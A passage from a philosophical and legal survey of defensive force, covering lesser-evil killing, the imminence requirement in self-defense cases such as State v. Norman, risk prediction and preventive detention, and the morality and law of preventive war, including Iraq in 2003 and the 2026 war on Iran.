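McMahan mentions an argument from Derek Parfit that supports the same conclusion. Parfit thought it wrong to treat people in ways they would not have sufficient reason to consent to. The five villagers could rationally agree to die as a side effect of saving a hundred civilians, but the civilians could not rationally agree to die to save the five. McMahan does not commit himself to this principle.

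The common reply is that nobody can be compelled to kill. If this is because becoming a killer is itself a heavy burden, as it surely is for many people, then the exemption depends on how badly Engineer would take it. Someone who could turn the trolley without much distress would have to do so.

Another defense is that the reasons on each side are too different to balance exactly. If they did balance exactly at five lives, preventing one additional broken leg would make turning the trolley compulsory, which seems absurd. It is more plausible that killing is wrong when it saves one person, optional over some range of higher numbers, and required when it saves enough. This view fits most people's intuitions and explains why nobody can name a precise threshold. Hallvard Lillehammer likewise defends the option not to turn the trolley in *Must we turn the trolley?* (2023), and Gordon-Solmon considers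 how best to support it in *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options* (2023).

Frowe returns to the question in *Help!* (2026) as part of a general theory of rescue. She argues that the duty to rescue is limited because our duty to use ourselves as a means of benefiting others is limited, not because we may care more about our own interests. This might help her with Workman, since the workman's right not to be used for the five need not include a right to block a rescue that harms him only as a side effect.

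### Should a defender add up the harm she does?

A defender who acts often can pass every test each time and still do enormous harm. Steinhoff imagines 500 other villagers, each with an anti-aircraft gun, trying to protect the five from the bombers. He argues that on McMahan's account all 500 make themselves liable to be killed, so the bombers may kill them one after another, and then the five, to save a hundred people.

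Kamm's method of judging each attacker separately would not limit how many attackers may be killed either. The encyclopedia lists several attempts to find a limit. David Rodin and Patrick Tomlin hold that the badness of killing can outweigh even a liability justification. Kerah Gordon-Solmon denies that every member of a large group of attackers is liable. McMahan has proposed a separate proportionality limit for such cases, so he may not have to accept Steinhoff's conclusion.

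Bazargan's view also limits how many partly responsible attackers may be killed to save one victim. Killing an attacker as responsible as Homeowner was in the earlier example infringes a right against 60 units of harm, so killing two infringes rights against 120 units to prevent 100. The limit doesn't apply to fully responsible attackers, because killing them infringes no such right.

Repeated rescues can kill more bystanders than the number of people they save, even if each rescue saves five people and kills only one bystander. Suppose raiders attack the same five villagers every month, and a defender can save them each time only by killing one bystander. After six months, the defender has killed six bystanders to keep five villagers alive. If each rescue instead saved five different people, a hundred rescues would save 500 and kill 100, so repetition would not change the ratio.

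If the defender looks only at the next raid, she will go on killing indefinitely. If she instead keeps a running total and insists on saving five people for each one she kills, she must abandon the villagers at the second raid, even though one more death would still save all five. It seems better to judge the whole series at the start, as far as she can foresee it. If she knows that the raids will continue, the first killing gives five people another month each, which may not be enough to justify it. She also has a much stronger reason to look for a way to end the raids, even one too expensive to be worthwhile for a single attack. Theron Pummer, interviewed in the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2023), discusses the related question of how rescuers' own sacrifices, as they build up over many rescues, affect what each rescue requires of them.

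Who bears the harm also matters. If each of a hundred operations exposes the same family to a 1 percent risk of death, the family has about a 63 percent chance of being killed. Each operation might be justified by the number of people it saves, but if the defender could have spread the risk more widely, the family has a complaint that we would miss by judging each operation separately.

Repetition also magnifies mistakes. Suppose a defender always expects to save five people for each bystander she kills but saves only two. One such result could be bad luck, but after a hundred rescues she has killed 100 bystanders to save 200 people, when she expected to save 500. Those results are evidence about the next rescue, and she has to consider them before deciding that it is worth a bystander's life.

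## Must an attack be imminent before force is used?

On the night of June 12, 1985, Judy Norman shot her husband in the back of the head while he slept. He had abused her for about twenty years. He put out cigarettes on her skin, made her eat pet food, forced her into prostitution and beat her when she earned too little. The violence grew worse in his last days. Sheriff's deputies told her they could not arrest him without a warrant, and she said he would kill her if she had him arrested. She took an overdose of pills and survived. The next day she told him she would have him committed for treatment, and he answered that he would cut her throat first. When she went to apply for welfare benefits, he followed her and made her come home.

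The trial judge did not let the jury consider self-defense, and the jury convicted Norman of voluntary manslaughter. An appeals court ordered a new trial. The Supreme Court of North Carolina's *State of North Carolina v. Judy Ann Laws Norman* (1989) reversed that decision and left her six-year sentence in place. The majority held that a killing can be self-defense only if the defender reasonably believes she faces imminent death or great bodily harm, meaning a danger she must meet at once and cannot guard against by calling for help. A psychologist had testified that Norman thought her death was inevitable, but the majority answered that believing something will happen eventually is different from believing it is about to happen.

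Some of the majority's reasons were not about timing. It thought Norman had ample opportunity to stop the abuse in other ways, and it doubted that her husband would have killed her, since she had no evidence that he had ever given her a life-threatening injury. It also feared that a looser rule would let wives kill abusive husbands based on their own predictions. Justice Martin, dissenting, thought the jury should have decided whether her fear was reasonable. He argued that the next attack is always imminent for a woman who never feels safe, even while her abuser sleeps. That stretches the word too far, but it raises the good question of why it should matter how soon an attack will come if the victim cannot escape it.

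The state's courts have kept to the rule. Justice Parker, who had written the appeals court's opinion in Norman's favor, concurred in the Supreme Court of North Carolina's *State of North Carolina v. Pamela Warlick Grant* (1996) and noted that the reversal of that opinion was now binding.

### What the requirement is for

Third parties face the same requirement. Illinois, for example, lets a person defend himself "or another" against someone's imminent use of unlawful force. A neighbor who shot Norman's husband while he slept would have had the same difficulty in court as she did.

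Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, argues that imminence matters only as a sign that force is necessary. The further off an attack is, the more likely it is that something gentler will prevent it. But sometimes a victim has to use force now to survive a later attack, and Allhoff thinks the victim may do so.

On this view, courts sometimes reach the right result for the wrong reason. In a 1978 Nebraska case, a prisoner named Schroeder stabbed a sleeping cellmate who had threatened him before going to bed. The court said no assault was imminent. Allhoff thinks it could have said instead that Schroeder should have reported the threat to the warden, even though the prison had apparently ignored his earlier request for a transfer. He is less sure that Norman's claim should have failed, but if it should have, the reason could be that she was able to leave.

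Allhoff tries to separate imminence from necessity with invented cases. In Space Walk, Denise is about to cut the tether that holds Carl to a space station. Carl has a pistol, and his suit would keep him alive for two days if he drifted away. Allhoff thinks Carl may shoot her even though his death is not imminent. The case doesn't quite separate the two, because Denise's attack is imminent even if the death it will cause is not. In a better case, Albert is locked in a cell with one bullet while Bertha leaves to fetch a crowd of attackers. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, an influential American model statute, would permit force in a similar case. The code requires force to be "immediately necessary" but does not require the attack to be imminent.

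Christopher, in *Targeted Killing and the Imminence Requirement*, adds that the requirement gives attackers a head start. If a sheepherder in a Western may not reach for his gun until the gunslinger does, he will survive only if he is much faster. Christopher would treat imminence as evidence that force was justified, but not as decisive. He imagines that Norman decides not to shoot because the law requires her to wait, and a second later her husband wakes and kills her with a gun hidden under his pillow. It seems odd to say that he posed no imminent threat while he slept. But if he did, then the real husband might have too, and the real Norman lacked only evidence of it.

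If only the defender's need matters, however, he might be permitted to kill people who have done nothing. Ferzan, in *Defending Imminence* (2004), describes a man having an affair with the wife of a hot-tempered friend. The friend always carries a gun and draws faster than the man does. Sooner or later the wife will confess, and the friend will kill him. If a defender may act as early as his safety requires, the man may shoot his friend now, while the friend doesn't know about the affair and intends no harm.

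Allhoff replies that the man could move away or ask for police protection. But Allhoff accepts that the man may kill his friend if nothing else would work. This is a serious problem for the theory. The friend is not yet responsible for any threat, so on most accounts of liability he keeps his full right not to be killed, and killing him is not the lesser evil. A stranger who shot the friend on the man's behalf could not even appeal to a prerogative.

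Ferzan concludes that self-defense is a right to respond to aggression, and that necessity limits this right but does not create it. Aggression requires an act, just as the crime of attempt requires more than a wish to commit the crime, and she thinks the imminence requirement exists to ensure that such an act has occurred. An intention is not enough, because people form intentions conditionally and often drop them. She gives the example of the sailors Dudley and Stephens, who killed the cabin boy for food while starving in a lifeboat in 1884. Perhaps they had to do it to survive, but they were not defending themselves against him, as they would have been if he had lunged at them with a knife.

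Ferzan's own view is looser than the usual rule. In a case she takes from Robert Schopp, two hikers are crossing a desert, and one has repeatedly tried to kill the other. He now walks ahead with a box of rat poison, promising to poison the next water hole, while his victim has a sprained ankle and little water left. The poisoning is not yet imminent, but Ferzan thinks the victim may kill him now, because his earlier attempts, his threat and his ability to carry it out already amount to aggression. She concedes that imminence is sometimes too strict a test. She instead requires that the other person has already begun some form of aggression, though she admits that it is hard to say how far he must have gone.

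Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and Imminence*, agrees that force against a distant threat is not self-defense, but thinks it can be justified by a moral version of German law's separate justification for emergencies, with tighter limits. In his case Attack, Carl shouts a threat and points a gun at you from seven steps away. Shooting him is almost certain to save you, while a Taser would work nine times in ten. Steinhoff thinks you may shoot. In Murder Plan, Dave has bought a gun to kill you in two weeks and is now asleep. You can shoot him, or lock him up until the police arrive, which would again work nine times in ten. Steinhoff thinks that in this case you must accept some extra risk to spare him. He allows that ten percentage points of added risk may be too much to ask, but thinks two or five might not be.

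The emergency justification also requires the harm prevented to be greater relative to the harm done. Steinhoff thinks Dave may shoot you if he wakes to find you standing over him with a gun, whereas Carl may not shoot back. Presumably Dave could also shoot a rescuer acting on your behalf.

This last claim is the hardest to accept. Dave created the danger by planning a murder, and he could have ended it by giving up the plan. Steinhoff says nobody could reasonably expect him to lie still, but that may only excuse his shooting, not make it permissible. The claim about extra risk is more convincing because it reflects how much less certain the attack is and how much more time there is to stop it gently.

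McMahan would treat Dave more harshly. He argues that merely forming an intention to murder someone next week can make a person liable to be killed, if it raises the victim's risk and killing him now is the only way to prevent the murder. Steinhoff answers that forming an intention does not always raise the risk. Some people rarely carry out their intentions, and someone might be so shocked at himself that he becomes less dangerous.

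### A captor who will kill in a week

Paul Robinson's best-known example seems to show that a victim may use force before an attack is imminent. A kidnapper tells his captive that he will kill him in a week. Each morning, when the kidnapper brings food, the captive has a chance to kill him and escape. Almost everyone agrees that the captive does not have to wait until the kidnapper is standing over him with a knife.

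On the necessity view, it is unclear on which morning the captive may act. If every morning offers an equally good chance, killing on the first is not strictly necessary, and Robinson worried that the Model Penal Code's wording might make the captive wait until the last. But waiting is usually risky. Suppose the captive has a 5 percent chance each day of losing his opportunity, because the kidnapper ties him up or decides to kill him early. Waiting six days then gives him about a 26 percent chance of losing it. He would need a good prospect of rescue, or of the kidnapper relenting, to make waiting worthwhile.

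Ferzan and Steinhoff answer more simply that kidnapping is itself an ongoing attack, so the captive may respond to it on the first morning. McMahan objects that a short captivity alone would not justify killing, so the murder planned for next week must be part of the justification. Steinhoff grants this, since an attack's seriousness depends partly on what it threatens, but he denies that the same distant threat would justify as much force if the victim were free.

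All three accounts allow the captive to act, so the example doesn't favor any of them, but it does suggest another way to look at Norman. Ferzan argues that if Norman really could not escape, she was a hostage and could use deadly force to end her captivity, whether or not her husband would ever have killed her. On this view, the court should have treated the captivity itself as the attack. Much then depends on whether she could have left. She walked to her mother's house that night, but whenever she had left before, her husband had found her, brought her home and beaten her.

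When a captor is asleep, a rescuer often has a reason not to kill him, because a rescuer who can lead the captive out should do that instead. Killing becomes necessary only if the captor would find her again and nobody could keep her safe, which is how Norman saw her own situation.

To distinguish the accounts, we need a case without captivity. Ferzan describes a Texas case that comes close. Nelda Lane had left her husband. He telephoned after midnight, said he would track her down and kill her and their daughter, and described how he would do it. He had also told friends he wanted her dead. After pacing all night, she drove eight miles to his house and shot him as he slept. The court refused to let her claim self-defense.

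Allhoff's account would let Lane act if nothing else could have protected her, which is far from clear. Under Steinhoff's account, she could appeal only to the emergency justification and would have to accept some risk to herself before killing her husband. Ferzan asks whether Lane could have acted when he bought a weapon, when he came to her house, or only when he broke in. An explicit threat to kill, from a man known to be violent, looks more like the start of an attack than a private intention does. But if a threat always counted as aggression, people could justifiably kill over threats made in anger that would never be carried out.

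### What waiting buys

Waiting lets a defender learn more about whether an attack is coming, which matters most when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people will attack someone, and a test correctly flags 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Will not attack | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
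| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 people the test flags, or about 15 percent, will attack anyone. The other 495 are harmless. They outnumber the attackers because the test is applied to far more harmless people than attackers, so even a small error rate flags many of them.

Suppose the defender waits for a second piece of evidence that is just as accurate as the first and independent of it. It flags 81 of the 90 attackers, but only about 25 of the 495 harmless people. More than three-quarters of those flagged twice are attackers, but the number of attackers missed rises from 10 to 19 of the original 100. There is no gain if the second piece of evidence merely repeats the first, as when two neighbors pass on the same rumor.

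Real predictions of violence are much less accurate than this. *Use of Risk Assessment Instruments to Predict Violence and Antisocial Behaviour* (Fazel et al. 2012) combined studies of 73 samples, covering 24,827 people. In the median sample, only 41 percent of the people rated likely to be violent went on to commit a violent offense. The tools were better at identifying people who were safe, and a median of 91 percent of those rated low risk did not offend. Prediction was also relatively easy in these samples, because almost a quarter of the people studied went on to offend.

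*The Predictive Performance of Criminal Risk Assessment Tools Used at Sentencing* (2022), a later review by Fazel and colleagues, covered 11 tools. It reported the chance that a tool would rate a randomly chosen reoffender as riskier than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. In independent studies of more than 500 people, the tools scored between 0.57 and 0.75. The invented test would score about 0.93. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a tool at the top of the real range that wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless people would catch only about a quarter of the attackers. If 1 percent of the people assessed were attackers, about one in twenty of those it flagged would be an attacker.

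A victim may have far more information than a screening tool uses. Norman had twenty years of evidence about one man, and waiting until he woke would have taught her little about whether he would beat her again. It remained uncertain whether he would kill or maim her, and the court would not allow deadly force to prevent anything less. People who think the court decided wrongly may disagree with it about how much harm justifies killing, as well as about how long she should have waited.

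Waiting also gives the other person a chance to change his mind. Joshua Dressler, whom Ferzan quotes, observes that people are harder to predict than funnel clouds because they can choose what to do. Steinhoff cites psychological research suggesting that this freedom shrinks as the moment to act approaches, because people who have tied an action to a particular trigger tend to carry it out almost automatically when it comes. A man who plans a murder for next month may think better of it while he goes to work, pays his bills and talks to his family, but he probably won't once he is raising his gun.

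Steinhoff's main reason for restraint, however, is to protect innocent people whom defenders mistake for attackers. This is a better reason than concern for would-be murderers, who have only a weak claim to have their victims run risks for them. It also explains why the argument for waiting weakens as the evidence improves. Steinhoff replies that a general rule can rest on what is usually true, and that plans are usually less certain than attacks under way.

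The potential victim bears most of the burden of waiting. A third party who advises her to wait should therefore be ready to ease that burden, for example by staying with her or finding her somewhere safe. Under the law, Norman had to rely on others for protection, but nobody came when her family called the sheriff's department on the day her husband died.

### Restraint in place of harm

Many threats too uncertain to justify killing may still justify something milder. In the example above, killing everyone the first test flags would kill five and a half harmless people for every attacker it stopped. If everyone flagged were confined for a month, harmless people would lose five and a half months of freedom for every attacker stopped. Some people would accept that if the attacks are murders and a month is long enough to prevent them. If the confinement lasted ten years, harmless people would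 lose 55 years of freedom per attacker, which is much harder to defend.

Quarantine is the most familiar restraint on people who have done nothing wrong. A person with a dangerous infection is not liable to be confined, so confinement must be justified as the lesser evil. That justification requires that the threat be serious and the measure be the least restrictive one that will work. The confined person is also owed decent treatment and perhaps compensation. Warnings and threats of punishment could not replace confinement, because people cannot choose to stop being infectious.

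Protective orders are different because they depend on the choices of the person they restrain. When a court orders a violent husband to stay away, it takes little from him if he had no right to come near, and he is free to obey. If he comes to the house anyway, the police can act on the breach without guessing what he intends. But an order does not physically stop anyone. Ferzan cites research that separation and restraining orders can work very well against some abusers and be extremely dangerous with others, depending on why they abuse.

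Preventive detention does not depend on the person's cooperation and is harder to justify. Criminal law normally punishes responsible people for what they have done, while civil commitment deals with people who are dangerous and not responsible. That leaves people who are dangerous and responsible but have not yet harmed anyone. Alexander and Ferzan, in *Danger*, object that legislatures have tried to reach these people by expanding the crimes of preparation, which punishes people who have not yet done anything culpable. They would rather restrict such people's liberty openly, as a preventive measure.

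Ferzan (2011), in *Beyond Crime and Commitment*, extends the idea that a person can be liable to defensive force. She argues that a dangerous person who begins a course of criminal conduct gives the state a right to stop him, and she calls this liability to preventive interference. Carnegie Council's *Kim Ferzan on Preventive Justice* (2013) describes it as part of a proposed system of preventive justice separate from criminal law. Someone who has only fantasized about a murder would not be liable, but someone who has started to prepare one could be, even though nobody may yet kill him in self-defense.

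An obvious objection is that this treats a responsible person as if he could not choose otherwise. *The Preventive State*, a Law & Liberty review of a book by Michael Corrado, describes a principle that Corrado finds in American criminal justice: the state may use force to control crime by responsible people only through punishment and the threat of it, however dangerous they are. It tells them the penalty and leaves the decision to them. If the state locks up a man because he will probably commit a murder, it treats him much like someone quarantined for an infection.

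Ferzan reasonably answers that the man has already made a choice. The state restrains him because of what he has begun to do, and nobody thinks that stopping an attacker in mid-swing denies that he is a responsible agent. This answer is weaker the earlier the state steps in. A man who has bought a gun and a map can still throw them away, and Alexander and Ferzan think that a person should not be punished for an attempt while he can still call it off. They can reply that restraint is not punishment, but the two may feel much the same to a man who is locked up.

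Requiring a first step also improves the evidence. Suppose that 1 percent of people in general will carry out an attack, but 30 percent of those who have begun preparing one will. If we apply the original test to 10,000 people who have begun preparing, it flags 2,700 attackers and 350 harmless people, so about 89 percent of those it flags are attackers. The test is no more accurate than before, but the result is better because a larger share of the people tested are attackers.

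Restraint is harder to justify when a private defender uses it than when the state does. A court can hear the suspect's side, review the decision and release him. A neighbor who locks a man in a cellar because of a rumored plan can offer none of these safeguards, and if the rumor is false, the neighbor has attacked an innocent man. Restraining someone briefly until the police arrive, as in Murder Plan, is much easier to justify.

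Detention also makes mistaken predictions of violence hard to detect, because a detained person who would never have hurt anyone has no chance to show it. His peaceful conduct in custody may look like proof that detention works. A mistaken release, by contrast, becomes obvious when the person goes on to kill. Officials who want to know how often they are wrong therefore need to test their predictions on people who stay free.

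## Is preventive war ever justified?

In a preventive war, a government attacks because it expects to be attacked in a few years. As with preventive detention, nobody then learns whether the expected harm would have happened. A mistaken war is also far more harmful than a mistaken detention, because it can kill thousands of people.

McMahan (2006), in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, sets out the usual distinctions. A state uses defensive force against an attack that is under way, pre-emptive force against one that is about to begin, and preventive force against a possible attack that is further off and may never come.

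The best-known legal test for pre-emption comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was carrying supplies to Canadian rebels. British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and burned it in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation" (quoted in Ferzan). Read literally, this test rules out almost every first strike, because armies need time to plan one.

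Article 51 of the UN Charter looks stricter still. It preserves the right of individual or collective self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers conclude that even pre-emption is illegal. Others think the older right to meet an imminent attack survived the Charter. Few dispute that the Charter forbids preventive war unless the Security Council authorizes it.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer proposed a moral test looser than Webster's. A state may strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it, the enemy is preparing in a way that makes this intention a real danger, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. Threatening speeches alone are not enough, and neither is an ordinary arms race.

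Walzer's main example was Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. In the preceding three weeks, Egypt had expelled UN peacekeepers from Sinai, moved a large army toward the border and closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's route to the Red Sea. Its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had said that if war came, the aim would be to destroy Israel. Delay also favored Egypt, because its regular soldiers could stay in Sinai indefinitely, while Israel had called up reservists whom its economy could not spare for long. On June 5, Israel's air force destroyed most of Egypt's planes on the ground.

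Walzer thought that Nasser probably did not intend to start a war and would have been happy to keep the straits closed without one. He still judged the strike legitimate because Israel had good reason to be afraid. That makes the strike permissible in the evidence-relative sense, but it may have been wrong given all the facts. McMahan suggests a firmer basis for the strike, which is that Egypt had arguably already wronged Israel by closing an international waterway. That wrong was too small to justify a war by itself, but it made Egypt liable to some force, and the blockade and the threat of attack together may have been serious enough to justify war.

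In *Israel must retain the right to strike Iran first* (2026), Zaki Shalom and Kobi Michael contrast 1967 with 1956, when Israel attacked Egypt after a huge Czechoslovak arms deal. They call the 1956 war preventive, acknowledging that Egypt was not preparing an immediate offensive.

### The 2002 strategy and the invasion of Iraq

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration argued that these tests were out of date. The National Security Strategy of 2002 noted that lawyers had often looked for a visible mobilization of armies before allowing a first strike. Terrorists and "rogue states" would give no such warning, the administration argued, so the idea of an imminent threat had to change. The United States would act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

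McMahan objects that an attack of this kind is not imminent in any ordinary sense. In his view, the administration was claiming a right to preventive war under the less controversial name of pre-emption. Vice President Dick Cheney came close to admitting this in October 2003, when he mocked critics who objected that the threat from Iraq had not been imminent.

The administration's argument is somewhat persuasive when applied to terrorists, who hide and are hard to deter. But Walzer's test already allows a state to strike a group that is actively preparing an attack. The 2002 strategy went further by permitting war without evidence of such preparations.

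Ferzan lists three legal arguments that the Bush administration gave for invading Iraq in March 2003: the Security Council had implicitly authorized the invasion, it would liberate the Iraqi people, and it was self-defense. Bush asked Americans to imagine the September 11 hijackers with weapons from Saddam Hussein. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Even if it had, the argument relied on guesses that Saddam would give the weapons to terrorists, that the terrorists would choose an American target, and that they would succeed. If each step had a 30 percent chance, the chance of all three would be less than 3 percent.

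McMahan adds that the administration could not have applied its reasoning consistently. The administration cited Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, its recent aggressive war and its threats. Critics pointed out that much the same was true of the United States, yet no American official would have accepted that Iraq, Iran or North Korea had a right to attack the United States first.

The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) predicted that, after Iraq, it would be "close to impossible" to win a consensus for another preventive war.

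### Soldiers who have done nothing yet

McMahan thinks a preventive war faces an objection based on whom it kills, even when, unlike in Iraq, the evidence of a future attack is good. Enemy soldiers who have not mobilized are training, repairing trucks or taking leave, and as Walzer observed, these are legitimate activities that threaten nobody.

McMahan compares the soldiers attacked in a preventive war with an imaginary five-year-old whose genes make it more than 99 percent certain that he will become a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. It may be permissible to keep the boy away from other people for life. But he has done nothing to make himself liable, so confining him would wrong him, and society would owe him as normal and happy a life as possible. Preventive war seems to treat soldiers the same way, except that it kills them rather than confining them.

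McMahan thinks that even an intention to attack can make someone liable to preventive force. A state can also become liable through a smaller wrong that increases the danger of a larger one, as Egypt arguably did in 1967. If Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction in 2003, keeping them would have violated the 1991 ceasefire and endangered its neighbors. McMahan thinks this might have made Iraq liable to preventive action.

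But the political leaders and generals who plan a war rarely die in it, and the bombs fall instead on soldiers who may never have heard of the plans. One could argue that these soldiers are liable because they would obey an order to attack. McMahan rejects this argument because nearly all soldiers in history would have obeyed such an order. Most people might too, since many volunteers in Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks.

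McMahan gives more weight to voluntary enlistment. People who enlist commit themselves to fight when ordered, and once their government starts planning an unjust war, that choice contributes to the danger. Conscripts made no such choice and bear much less responsibility. Soldiers who will have left the army before the attack bear none. If conscripts serve two years and the army takes in the same number each month, only a quarter of those now in uniform will still be serving in 18 months.

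Many of the deaths in a preventive war would therefore need a lesser-evil justification. Suppose a war would kill 5,000 soldiers who are not liable and remove a 20 percent chance of an attack that would kill 50,000 people. It would save 10,000 lives in expectation, or two for each soldier killed. That is well short of the five to one in Trolley, and the soldiers' deaths would be intended, whereas Workman's is a side effect. The chance of attack would have to be 50 percent to reach five to one. Civilian deaths, such as the deaths of children in Minab, would raise the requirement further.

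A critic could reply that McMahan's argument also counts against pre-emptive war. An Egyptian conscript in Sinai in June 1967 probably knew no more about Nasser's intentions than a conscript in Cairo. If ignorance and compulsion protect the man in Cairo, they should do much to protect the man in Sinai, and then even a justified pre-emptive war would mostly kill people who are barely liable. McMahan could answer that the man in Sinai is at least part of the danger, and that a slight difference in responsibility can decide who should bear a harm, as he argues about Conscientious Driver. This answer is consistent, but it makes the moral difference between pre-emptive and preventive war smaller than the legal one.

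McMahan concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but is very rarely justifiable in practice.

### What if every state could do it?

In *Preventive War* (2004), David Luban objects to a general permission for a different reason. He asks what would happen if states mostly followed a rule allowing them to attack whenever fighting now seemed better than fighting later.

A general rule allowing preventive war would permit many wars. Henry Kissinger warned in 2002 that it would entitle India and Pakistan to attack each other, and Luban thinks it would do the same for rivals in every other trouble spot. Governments would have to base decisions about war on predictions that reasonable people dispute, and fear makes mistakes more likely. A rival's intentions are hard to predict because even the rival government may not know what it will intend in five years.

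The rule would also create new threats. If Pakistan is allowed to attack India because India might attack later, India has more reason to fear Pakistan, and so more reason to attack first. Dishonest governments could exploit the rule by exaggerating threats, but Luban gives this less weight because the other problems arise even when everyone acts in good faith.

Supporters of preventive war reply that a small war now can prevent a much larger one later, and they usually cite Hitler. Luban answers that nobody can test this by experiment, and that states which treated war as an ordinary instrument of policy killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century. The death toll is weak evidence about a rule on preventive war, since some of those states wanted conquest and would have fought under any rule. Luban's argument about mutual fear is stronger because it applies even to states that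 want only to be safe.

Luban does make an exception for rogue states. He identifies them by their militarism, an ideology that favors violence, a record of acting on that ideology, and a growing ability to threaten others. He argues that an attack by such a state can count as imminent because it is very probable, even if it is not close in time. On this basis, Britain and France might have been justified in attacking Germany in 1935 or 1936.

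Luban does not let governments establish a high probability of attack just by adding up the risk over many years. If the chance of an attack is *p* each year, the chance of at least one attack in *N* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. At 10 percent a year, this passes 80 percent after a little more than 15 years, although a rival with a 10 percent chance of attacking this year probably does not intend to. Luban therefore requires evidence of the rival's intentions. The danger must also be an armed attack. If economic losses counted, Japan could have justified Pearl Harbor by citing the US Navy's power to cut off its imports.

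Rogue states are easier to identify in retrospect. Luban notes that in 1937 Winston Churchill still thought Hitler might become one of history's great figures. McMahan adds that citizens of most countries believe the threats they face are unjust and the ones they pose are just, so governments would regularly misapply even a sound rule.

Luban's exception also applies only to the threatened state, not to third parties. He thought any new Iraqi weapons would have threatened Iran or perhaps Israel, so those countries might have had a case for preventive war, but the United States and Britain did not. This conflicts with Thomson's view that a rescuer may generally do what the victim may do. The restriction makes sense as a way to limit wars, because a rogue state has only a few likely victims but nearly two hundred possible attackers. However, it disadvantages weak countries, which may be permitted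 to fight a preventive war but unable to win one without allies.

### Reviewing the evidence before and after

In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2004) propose regulating preventive war rather than forbidding it. A state would have to present its evidence to the Security Council before attacking and agree to let an impartial body review the war afterward. If the review found that the state's claims were false or its force disproportionate, the state would face penalties and, if it was occupying the other country, lose much of its control over the occupation. States that opposed the war would also face penalties if the review went against them. If the Council blocked the war, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would conduct similar reviews.

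This is much more demanding than Article 51, which requires a state that uses force in self-defense to report to the Council immediately. The state reports on itself, and Article 51 sets no standard for the report and no penalty for a bad one.

A powerful state might refuse to pay. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it deposit assets with a third party in advance, as in the 1981 settlement of the US-Iran hostage crisis. The Council could also agree beforehand to treat decisions about the review as procedural, so that they would need nine votes and the attacker could not veto them. States also have a financial reason to seek approval. Other countries paid about 80 percent of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had approved, while the United States was paying more than 80 percent of the cost of the 2003 Iraq War. Still, a government willing to ignore the Council could also refuse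 to deposit anything.

In a review after the war, inspectors can find out whether a country had the weapons that its attacker described. In Iraq's case, this would have been enough to discredit the main argument for war. But they cannot determine whether a government that no longer exists would have used such weapons. Penalizing states for blocking a war is especially hard, since the absence of an attack so far does not show that none will come.

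A review also cannot make a soldier liable to be killed. At most, it could help show that killing him was the lesser evil. In his *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, McMahan accepts most of Doyle's proposed laws and institutions but makes a related criticism, that Doyle largely overlooks an important moral constraint on preventive war.

### The 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026*, Ambassador Mike Waltz told the Security Council that the war was a defense against Iranian "attacks and ongoing threats". He said it aimed to protect American forces in the region, keep commerce moving through the Strait of Hormuz, and protect allies from Iran and its proxies. McBrien (2026), in *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC*, notes that the United States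 claimed both self-defense and the collective self-defense of Israel.

The American explanation had changed since the previous year. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22, 2025, and said in its *Letter dated 27 June 2025* that it had acted to eliminate Iran's nuclear program and the threat the program posed to Israel. That comes close to openly stating a preventive aim. The 2026 letter begins with attacks as well as threats, which brings it closer to the wording of Article 51.

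In *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, Brian Finucane (2026), a former State Department lawyer, argues that the letter fails to identify a legal basis for attacking Iran. The phrase "ongoing threats" does not supply one, because a threat can continue for decades without becoming imminent. Past attacks are not enough either if they have ended and no more are imminent. *Emergency Special Session on the US-Israeli War Against Iran* (2026), a letter from the American rights group DAWN, calls the war aggression and urges the General Assembly to act because the United States would veto any Security Council resolution against the war.

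Shalom and Michael make the best case for striking first, although they were writing in July about what Israel should do next. They argue that a small country with no room to retreat cannot let enemies who call for its destruction decide when a war begins. If those enemies know that Israel will wait for clear signs of an attack, they can build up their weapons while stopping just short of such signs. Shalom and Michael cite 1973, when Israel held back, partly under American pressure, and suffered serious early losses to Egypt and Syria. They would allow preventive action only in exceptional circumstances, and they do not call for an immediate all-out war.

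The point about thresholds is good, and waiting is riskier for Israel than for a large country. But in 1973, Israel's chief of staff was asking for a pre-emptive strike against an attack that was about to begin, so that example does not support a war fought years before any attack. Iran could also use much of the same argument, since the United States had bombed it eight months before the war and it had good reason to expect more. A supporter of the war can answer that Iran's threats were unjust and that the threats against Iran were responses to them. If that is true, the two sides are not in the same moral position, but a general permission to strike first would still tempt both.

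Whether the war was pre-emptive or preventive depends on what Iran was doing, and what the attackers had good reason to believe, before February 28:

| Situation before the war | Kind of war |
|---|---|
| Iran, or armed groups under its direction, were carrying out an armed attack that had not ended | Neither: defense against an attack under way |
| Iran had decided to attack, its forces were getting ready, and waiting would have made defense much harder | Pre-emptive |
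| Iran was not about to attack, but was likely to do so later with weapons it was developing | Preventive |
| Past attacks had ended, and no new attack was likely | Neither: retaliation or aggression |

The United States aimed to protect shipping. If Iran had unlawfully closed the Strait of Hormuz before the United States and Israel attacked, the closure could have counted toward a case for war, as McMahan thinks Egypt's blockade of the Straits of Tiran did. If Iran interfered with shipping only after the attack, that interference cannot help to justify it.

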